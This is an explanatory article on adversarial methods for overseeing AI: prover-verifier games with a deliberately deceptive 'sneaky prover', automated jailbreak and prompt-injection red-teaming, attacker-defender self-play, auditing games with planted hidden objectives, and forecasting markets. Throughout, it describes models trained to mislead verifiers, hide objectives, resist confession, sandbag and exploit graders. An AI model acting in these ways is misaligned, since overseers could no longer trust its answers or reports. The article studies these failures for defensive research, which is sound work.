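This pushes the helpful prover to write solutions that the verifier can follow. It may also reduce accuracy, because a correct but unconvincing solution earns no more than a wrong one.

### The 2024 results and the price of readability

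In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to write wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round, none could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps, but the main experiment's verifier remained vulnerable until round 4. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover of the same size could predict its mistakes more easily.

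Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they had trained one model only to give correct answers. It began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible, so people took longer to check them and made more mistakes. People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end, they could check them as well as the initial model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

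The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the figures at 60% and 80%, respectively. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge, but that evidence comes from a flawed pilot. Ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy.

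Later models show a weaker version of the same trade-off. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave small models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that a weaker model can use.

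### When the deceiver's effort is informative

The joint-effort test gives opposite results within a round and across rounds. Within a round, the verifier doesn't change, and both roles learn to raise their scores. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, so the extra effort misled the verifier, as can happen when the judge is frozen. The next verifier trained on those solutions and was harder to fool. The sneaky prover's effort therefore becomes informative only after someone has labelled its output and trained the verifier on it.

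The deceptions must also resemble mistakes that the verifier will meet in use. In an early round, a sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade sales speculated about the seller's relatives. A verifier learns little from rejecting that. Two rounds later, a solution about painting rooms was sensible throughout except that it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which added an extra can of paint to the bill. (Progress was uneven, and another solution from the same round said that November has 11 days.)

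If the helpful and sneaky provers write differently, the verifier can also learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of the errors. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. When Kirchner and colleagues instead tried a reward that put fitting the prover's role ahead of being convincing, the two styles stayed distinct, and the sneaky prover didn't take consistently longer to succeed in later rounds.

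Retraining the verifier can help even without a deceiver, because the solutions it judges keep changing. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier while the solution-writing model improved led to worse results on all five benchmarks.

The sneaky prover is needed only during training, so a developer doesn't have to release a system that has learned to deceive. But in the 2024 experiment the same model played both provers under different prompts, so the weights a developer would deploy had also been trained to deceive. Training a separate copy for the sneaky role would avoid this. Hammond and Adam-Day warn more generally that training powerful systems to mislead a verifier could make them better at manipulating people.

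### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could turn the first model's reasoning into a readable explanation. Kim and Lee built what they call a decoupled prover-verifier game on this idea.

| Player | What it sees | What it earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The problem | A correct answer (it trains first and then stays fixed) |
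| Faithful translator | The problem and the solver's solution | A convincing explanation that keeps the solver's answer |
| Sneaky translator | The same, plus the true answer | A convincing explanation of a wrong answer |
| Verifier | The problem and one explanation | Telling correct answers from wrong ones |

They prove that when the verifier moves first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here requires only that the verifier accept the faithful translator's explanation whenever its answer is correct. The guarantee therefore still holds if the solver makes mistakes, and the verifier should catch them.

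In the theorem, the faithful translator still earns reward for being convincing when the solver is wrong, which makes it a second deceiver. Kim and Lee reversed that part of the reward in training, so the translator lost reward for an unusually convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 new problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time. A prover trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time, while the faithful translator trained in the new game almost matched the solver, at 56.9%.

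That was nearly certain to happen, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The ordinary game may also have done badly for an unrelated reason. Its prover had to write the finished proof without reasoning privately first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be a main cause of the gap.

The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but the researchers didn't test whether people found its explanations easier to check. One of their examples gives reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated that the library lent 126 books today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps but gave the answer as 126. A reader has to supply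 the missing step to know which answer is right.

### Cycling, collapse and weak deceivers

A prover and verifier can keep training without making lasting progress. For example, the verifier may forget the prover's first trick while learning to resist a second, so the prover can return to the first. Training the verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

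In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to alter one step of a correct solution. The generator earns 1 if the altered step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Ordinary training methods can cycle or diverge in such a game, so the researchers penalised both players for moving far from their starting behaviour and adjusted each update according to how the previous one had changed the game. They also mixed in errors from past generators. Their convergence theorem covers an idealised version of the game, and they don't claim that the trained models reached equilibrium.

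They used the resulting verifier to guide other models through mathematics problems and reported an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival method. The scores they list for four of those models work out to average gains of about 2 to 3 points when each benchmark counts equally.

Training against a deceiver that rarely wins can make the verifier worse. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" inserts errors into solutions and a critic looks for them. One round of training raised the critic's score on a benchmark of reasoning errors from 70.8% to 76.8%. The researchers then matched the improved critic against the improved generator, which won only 13.2% of the time. Training on those games lowered the critic's score to 72.0%, possibly through overfitting. When the generator instead played the original critic in the second round, it won 32.5% of the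 time, and the final critic trained on those games scored 77.7%.

A deceiver that stops winning may also make the verifier seem safer than it is. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to convince Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no special training as a verifier, of wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet's instructions included advice on fooling a smaller model. But Sonnet was only following instructions, and a prover trained against Haiku for thousands of steps might succeed far more often.

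The players can also settle into behaviour that teaches neither of them anything. *V₁* (2026) trains a single model to solve problems and judge solutions, and warns that it could learn to write empty answers because they are easy to mark as wrong. To prevent this, the paper trains the judging role only on pairs that include at least one correct solution. Hammond and Adam-Day saw some verifiers reject more and more programs. The training data included only the verifier's correct verdicts, so a verifier that started out rejecting most programs learned mostly from its correct rejections of bad ones. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answers greatly reduced the problem.

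### Training without true answers

Kirchner and colleagues need the correct answer to every training problem to train the verifier and to reward each role. Without it, they can't tell a sneaky solution that fooled the verifier from a correct one.

Later methods replace some of these labels. Chen and colleagues use a model to test each new step of a solution, so people don't have to mark it. The model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. If it succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one, they count the altered step as an error. This still requires the correct final answer, and they used human labels to prepare both players before the game began.

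*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between reward models instead. A reward model is a judge trained to predict which responses people prefer. The adversary looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, and the researchers treat these as bad responses when they retrain the first model. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find any. A language model could then train on the improved version for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the reward model's flaws. This works only when the two reward models have different weaknesses. If both score the same bad response highly, the adversary's search does not target it. Disagreement was a useful sign of poor quality only when it was large, and for ordinary responses it had almost no relation to quality.

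*CoVerRL* (2026) uses the majority answer among a model's own solutions as the provisional label. The same model, acting as verifier, then tries to filter out cases where the majority is wrong, and it trains as both solver and verifier on what remains. If 60 of 100 solutions share a mistake and the verifier misses it, training reinforces the mistake in both roles.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of problems with known answers might carry over to problems without known answers, but they trained on only one kind and didn't test on others.

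## Red-teaming: finding new faults or repeating known ones

The sneaky prover is one kind of red-team attacker, since it looks for ways to make another model fail and its successes become training data. Most red-teaming targets a model's conduct rather than its math. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to help with something it should refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and a model working for another person reads and obeys them.

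People can write only so many attacks by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to attack another. A classifier scored the target's replies for toxic language, and those scores became the attacker's reward.

### What each side earns

In the simplest current schemes, the attacker earns 1 if an attack works and 0 if it fails.

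The defender's reward is harder to design, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Refusal is also the wrong response to a prompt injection, since the user who set the task did nothing wrong. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that the defender earns only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Even so, a small Llama model went from completing 40% of ordinary tasks before this training to 26% to 30% afterwards, depending on which attacks it had trained on.

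The developer gets a collection of working attacks to learn from and a success rate to report. Both are hard to interpret unless the attacks vary. A thousand successes may expose many faults or only one. A low success rate may mean the defender is robust, or that the attacker keeps trying what the defender already resists. If the attacker only rewords a known attack and the defender only learns to reject the new wording, neither makes progress.

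### How paying for success narrows the attacks

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, alternately trained an attacker and a defender, and repeated the experiment three times. To measure variety, Tava used a model that turns texts into points, with similar texts close together, and averaged the distances between attacks with the same goal. After 24 updates to the attacker, the average distance had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value. Meanwhile, the share of goals on which the first attack worked rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

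A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause, and its evidence suggests that the reward is responsible. From the first round, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. Midway through one run, attacks with the most common four-word opening worked 35% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. If an attacker starts by using such an opening in half its attacks, and then each round uses it in proportion to its share of the previous round's successes, at those success rates its use would rise to 62.5% in the next round and 93% after five rounds.

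In the actual run, the most common opening rose from at most 16% of attacks to at least 83%. The defender hadn't learned to resist the remaining attacks, which still worked about half the time. Training made them rare because another approach worked slightly more often.

Training the defender delayed the attacker's loss of variety but didn't prevent it. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a defender that kept learning retained 89% of its original variety, compared with 50% for one facing a frozen defender. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the defender's updates were small, so a defender that learned faster might have changed the result.

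An attacker that finds only a narrow range of attacks can also produce poor training data for defenders. He and colleagues compared two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by training defenders on the attacks each had found. Against one Qwen model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded against the model on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after the same training on RL-Hammer's attacks. In three further comparisons the gap was only 2.5 to 5 points, or one or two of the 40 test tasks, and in one of them PISmith's attacks produced the better defender. These results suggest that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but they don't show that it usually makes the data worse.

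More successful attackers don't always produce less varied attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also gave its attackers a reward of 1 for each success. The best of them produced slightly less varied attacks than an untrained model, but among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to be more varied.

### Rewarding new kinds of attack

An obvious remedy is to give attackers extra reward for novelty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a bonus for attacks whose text differs from earlier ones. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues multiply the reward for success by a reward for diversity, so an attack has to score on both. But attackers can exploit a diversity measure. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by padding its attacks, so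 they added a length penalty. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's attacker earned its diversity bonus by changing wording and letter case while reusing the same strategy.

Making the attacker choose its words more randomly has the same weakness. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two such methods. One increased variety slightly but was difficult to tune. The other kept the word choices varied but didn't change the dominant strategy.

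He and colleagues reward new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts its target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduces the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. For each new attack, another model then rates how fully the listed strategies explain it, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The attacker's bonus is

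s(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that known strategies explain almost completely, with E at 0.9, earns a bonus of 0.1. An equally successful one with E at 0.1 earns 0.9, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is.

The list has to grow during training. If it never changed, the attacker could find one unlisted strategy and repeat it indefinitely. If it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could return to old strategies once they were no longer listed. The researchers therefore rebuild the list at intervals and keep the earlier entries.

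To measure the effect, He and colleagues checked how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate family of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. Against the Qwen model, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while the attacker with the new bonus reached about 0.60. Against a Llama model, the scores were about 0.35 and 0.77. The same kind of rating defines both the bonus and the measure of success, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Attackers that could revise their attempts hundreds of times succeeded against the resulting defenders on at most 10% of tasks. But the researchers had also changed how they trained the defender, so it's unclear from that result how much the bonus contributed.

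### Training attacker and defender together

A defender that trains on a fixed set of attacks may learn to recognise only those. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. The attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

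The method relies on a theorem about a zero-sum game in which harmful replies score below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. In equilibrium, no prompt can draw out a harmful reply. If one could, the attacker would use it to push the defender's score below zero, and the defender would do better by refusing every time. The judge decides what counts as harmful, so the theorem does not rule out judge hacking. Training also may not reach the equilibrium.

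Joint training kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas in joint training no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Tava's runs ended less well, but they used separate models for the attacker and defender and differed in too many other ways for us to tell what caused the contrast.

Joint training also produced a defender that was 17% safer than the same model trained on fixed attacks, averaged across 11 safety tests. Disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 37% of the time against the jointly trained defender, compared with 51% against the other. On DAN, an older collection of jailbreaks, about 10% of attacks succeeded against each defender.

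The gains against unseen attackers were smaller. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders against three attack methods that adapt to the target model, and found that training had cut the methods' success rates by an average of 31%. The most persistent method, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time against the largest Qwen model, down from 76%. These tests didn't include the defender trained on fixed attacks, so they can't show that joint training prepares a model better for unfamiliar attackers.

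Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender gives a bad reply, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse, so it gets no reward for provoking gibberish. They also use separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender.

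Bullwinkel and colleagues trained separate models too. They used figures from Paulus and colleagues to compare their defenders with those of the two earlier methods. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the same Qwen model after each kind of training.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
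| Liu and colleagues | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

The second row shows a smaller improvement than Liu and colleagues report. In their tests of a Qwen model of this size, joint training cut the attack success rate on HarmBench by about 12 percentage points, compared with two in the table. The table's figures come from researchers with a competing method.

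The last two rows come close to a joint-effort test, except that the attacker is stronger rather than harder-working. The stronger attacker produced a safer defender on all four tests, so its additional attacking ability was informative. The improvement was smallest on DAN, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attackers' narrow range left the defender unprepared for unfamiliar styles. The safer defender also helped with fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, 89% compared with 96% for the other defender. A defender learns little from a weak attacker. When both sides started untrained, the defender soon dominated because refusing clumsy attacks is easier than inventing good ones.

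OpenAI has used joint training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a main GPT-5 model. In smaller controlled runs, defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker trained alongside them rather than staying fixed. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attack, so the researchers used many defenders with different strengths. Attacks that worked on one defender then often failed on another, and the attacker had to probe for each one's weakness.

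All of these schemes still depend on an evaluator to decide whether an attack has worked. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the evaluator as a third player, using labels from a majority vote of several experts.

### Twenty teams and one easy fault

Attackers can also repeat one another's findings. Suppose twenty teams examine a model that has two faults. Each team has a 30% chance of finding the easy one and a 1% chance of finding the hard one. On average, six teams will report the easy fault, and five of those reports will be duplicates. The chance that anyone finds the hard fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Raising that chance to 90% by recruiting more teams would take 230 teams in total, and they would also submit about 69 reports of the easy fault.

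If the developer pays a $1,000 bounty for every valid report, a team can expect $300 from the easy fault and $10 from the hard one. If both searches take the same work, teams have little reason to attempt the hard one. If the developer pays only for the first report of each fault, a team can expect about $50 from the easy fault and $9 from the hard one. The ratio falls from 30 to about 5.5, and a bounty of about $5,500 for the hard fault would make the two equally attractive. But five of the six teams that find the easy fault go unpaid and may not come back. Announcing the easy fault as soon as someone reports it would spare the others the work. If the time saved doubled each team's chance of finding the hard fault, the chance that anyone finds it would rise from 18% to 33%.

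The calculation assumes the teams search independently. Twenty copies of one trained attacker may all try the same things, and if they do, their combined chance of finding the hard fault stays close to 1%. Human teams that search with the same AI model have a milder version of this problem.

Duplicate reports have some value. If six teams out of twenty find the same fault separately, criminals will probably find it too, so the developer should repair it first. If most faults were each reported by only one team, there are probably many more that nobody has found. In a real case that Wallace and colleagues mention, another research group independently discovered one of GPT-Red's most effective types of attack at about the same time.

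Public competitions involve far more searchers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thirteen models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 combinations, so there were at least 16 successes per combination on average. Some of those will have exploited different weaknesses, but the number of successes is a poor estimate of the number of faults.

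### Searching for a planted flaw

When a red team finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. An auditing game removes this doubt, because the organisers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three teams identified the objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

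Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the exercise into a reusable test, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI investigator with a choice of auditing tools then examined them. Flaws planted through invented documents were easier to find than flaws planted through examples of the behaviour, and more training against confession made flaws harder to find. The way a flaw is hidden can therefore make the game much easier or harder, so a success rate means little without a description of the method used.

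The game also has to include models without faults, because auditors who know that something is wrong may keep looking until they find something to report. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) mixed models that deliberately underperformed with models that didn't, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart.

A developer can plant flaws in a model to measure how well auditors search, though finding those flaws teaches the developer nothing new about the model. If auditors find eight of ten planted flaws, the developer has some reason to expect them to catch most natural flaws of a similar kind, but natural flaws may be better hidden or stranger than anything the developer thought to plant.

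### Which faults are worth finding

The value of finding a fault depends largely on what else improves when the developer fixes it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks but held out whole categories of task, including all programming work with tools. The model's resistance to attacks in the held-out categories still rose, to between just over 50% and 89%. The faults GPT-Red found evidently shared causes with others, so finding them helped the developer block more than the attacks used in training.

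Replaying old attacks is a much weaker test than writing new ones. Wallace and colleagues ran the human attacks from the competition's dataset against GPT-5.6, and none succeeded, apart from one that the automatic grader had misjudged. People wrote those attacks for earlier models, so the result shows that known attacks no longer work, but the same people might still succeed with new ones. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is a better test, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

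Some successful attacks reveal a fault only in the grading. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often looked for requests on which an automatic check would count a reasonable reply as a violation. Each such request raises the attacker's score, and training the defender on these requests could teach it to avoid good answers. The developer should correct the check instead of training the defender on them.

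Other faults are real but occur in only one model. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models in the competition. Qwen's developers can use these attacks to make repairs, but the makers of the other models can learn very little from them about their own.

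## Markets, forecasts and leaderboards as judges

In debate and red-teaming, a person or a model decides who won, and the competitors can learn to exploit that judge. Forecasters can't do this when events settle the question, because persuasion doesn't change whether it rains. The organiser still has to turn the outcome into a reward, and a badly designed reward can lead forecasters who know the right probability to report a different one.

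### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the reported probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses the logarithmic rule as an example. A forecaster who gives an event the probability x scores ln x if it happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. These scores are never above zero, so an organiser who wants people to take part can also pay them a fixed fee.

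Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Score the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

Forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting honestly. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports x, the expected score stops rising where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which happens only at x = p. A simpler rule might make the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a score of 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.4x, and would do best by reporting 100%.

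Hanson's market scoring rule applies the same idea to a shared estimate. It pays each trader the new estimate's score minus the old one's, so a trader who leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. Suppose the estimated chance of rain starts at 50%, one trader moves it to 70% and another moves it to 90%. If it rains, the first earns 0.34 and the second 0.25. If it stays dry, they lose 0.51 and 1.10. In either case, the traders' total depends only on the first and last estimates, so a patron who opens the market at 50% can lose at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many people trade.

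A fixed prize for the best forecast, by contrast, leads forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe. Suppose two forecasters both believe that rain is 70% likely, and the higher score wins 100. If both report 70%, they tie, and each expects 50. If one reports 71%, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, and so expects 70. The other then has reason to report 72%, and they push each other up to 100%. With ten forecasters at 100%, each expects 10, while one who switches to 99% wins alone if it stays dry, and so expects 30. In both cases, the prize rewards forecasters for differing from the others in the right direction.

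### Information that pays only its holder

A market scoring rule pays the first trader to bring in a fact and gives nothing to the second. This discourages traders from repeating what others have said, but it also gives two traders who can both find the same fact a reason to race for it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explains why the winner can profit without anyone else gaining.

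Suppose frost has damaged the wheat crop, and the news will raise the price from $100 to $120 a tonne. A merchant who hears an hour early buys 1,000 tonnes and makes $20,000. The people who sold too soon lose $20,000, and there is no more wheat than before. If the merchant paid $15,000 for the early report, he still gained $5,000, but the $15,000 of work behind the report only helped transfer money from the sellers to him. Hirshleifer asked how much a whole community should pay an outsider to tell everyone the future at once. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes the answer, "NONE", and objects that it defies common sense. The objection holds if people can act on the news, for instance by protecting the crop before the frost arrives, but Hirshleifer's answer applies where people can only trade what they already have.

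The same gap can arise when AI systems trade on forecasts. Hanson's rule gives the same reward for moving an estimate from 50% to 90% a minute before the answer becomes public as for doing so a year earlier, when someone could still have changed their plans.

Traders on stock exchanges race to act on new information milliseconds before their rivals. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York track the same index of American shares, so when the price of one moves, the other follows. For a few milliseconds, a dealer in New York may still be offering shares in the fund at the old price. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so the fastest buyer gets the bargain. Cramton, Budish and Shim studied this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), using exchange records accurate to the millisecond. As competition made traders faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97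 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but it remained about as profitable.

The dealers also have to race to withdraw old prices before someone accepts them. Because they sometimes lose, they charge ordinary investors more to trade. The spending on speed corrects the New York price a few milliseconds sooner, using information that anyone could already see in Chicago.

Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, collecting orders over an interval of, say, a tenth of a second and then processing them together at one price. Suppose news raises the value of a share to $100.10 while a dealer is still offering it at $100.00. The dealer has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, several firms that have seen the same news bid against one another, and the price rises towards $100.10 before anyone buys. Being a millisecond faster than a rival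 helps only if the news arrives in the last millisecond or so of the interval, about 1% of the time, so firms compete mainly on price.

### When a person's final opinion settles the market

For questions that no event will settle, Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* scores forecasts against what a person ends up believing.

Suppose a person has to judge whether a painting is genuine. One model, the predictor, estimates the final probability the person will give to "yes". A second model, the trader, writes an argument to shift that estimate as far as possible in either direction. The predictor revises its estimate, the trader writes another argument, and they continue until the estimate settles or the rounds run out. The person then reads everything and gives a final probability. Training rewards the predictor for coming close to that probability and the trader for the size of each shift.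 After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

An inexperienced predictor might start at 40%. The trader produces a dealer's receipt, which raises the figure to 75% and earns the trader 0.35. The trader then points out that the receipt's paper was made after the dealer's death, which lowers the figure to 10% and earns another 0.65. After many such questions, the predictor learns that doubtful receipts are later discredited. It now starts near 10%, and the receipt no longer moves it, because it is predicting the person's final opinion and not their first reaction. The trader can therefore profit from a deception that will later be exposed only until the predictor learns to expect the exposure.

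Misleading arguments can still earn rewards in several ways. A trader that plans ahead earns 1.0 by raising false hopes and then dashing them, but only 0.30 by going straight to the date of the paper. Hubinger therefore wants the trader to be *myopic*, so that it optimizes only for the reward for its current argument, and proposes inspecting it for signs of longer-term planning. Myopia only partly helps here, because even a myopic trader would open with the receipt, which earns 0.35 at once.

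The more serious danger is that a false argument convinces the person permanently. The predictor then learns to forecast the person's mistaken opinion of the painting, because the scoring rule, though proper, rewards honest forecasts of what the person will think. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, but hopes that cross-examination would expose lies, as in debate.

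A correction may also take too long to explain. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better, whereas in market making the person must reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the person can add only two at a time. A debate can settle it in about ten rounds of halving, as in the prime-counting example. Market making would take about a thousand arguments, since the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list. Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's own totals for the two halves, which a well-trained predictor would get right. The commenter doubted that this would work beyond arithmetic, where an argument may not lead to simpler claims and can be circular.

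### The 2025 test of market making

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 language models. Each model acted as both market maker, giving a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and trader, writing one sentence to shift that probability. The trader was told not to make anything up. Each run stopped after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table shows how far the final judgement improved on the model's first answer, in percentage points.

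| Models | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | Moral intuition (ETHICS) | Fairness (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Seven Qwen models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Four Llama models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(The paper gives an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on fairness, but its five results average −0.3.) Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Middle-sized Qwen models gained most, and the eight-billion-parameter version improved by 11 to 18 points. The larger of two open GPT models got slightly worse on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't make good use of the arguments, while the largest have less room to improve and may change their first answers too rarely.

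The gains provide little evidence about market incentives because nobody trained the models on the rewards. The trader tried to move the probability only because it was instructed to. The procedure also didn't use any person's final opinion. The market maker could revise its answer up to nine times and might have improved as much by reconsidering alone, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced the larger improvement over its own starting point. They didn't test a trader that tries to deceive, which is the most important case for oversight.

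### Buying information about information

A buyer has to see a piece of information to judge it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model inspect the offer on the buyer's behalf and decide whether to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the model can still lack another fact that would change its decision.

In their example, a buyer thinks an event is 10% likely. A seller knows a striking claim that would raise this to 40%, and some context that would then bring it down to 20%. Under the logarithmic score, a buyer who sees only the claim expects it to improve the forecast by 0.31, while a buyer who sees both expects an improvement of only 0.04. A seller who is paid what the buyer thinks the information is worth therefore leaves out the context. The buyer then pays more for information that makes the forecast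 about 0.05 worse than the original 10%, judged by everything the seller knows.

The proposed remedy is to let the buyer's model go back to the market, before it decides, and ask for information that would help it judge the offer. Other sellers respond, and the model can ask for help judging their responses in the same way, down to a fixed depth. A fact-checker can then earn money by selling the missing context.

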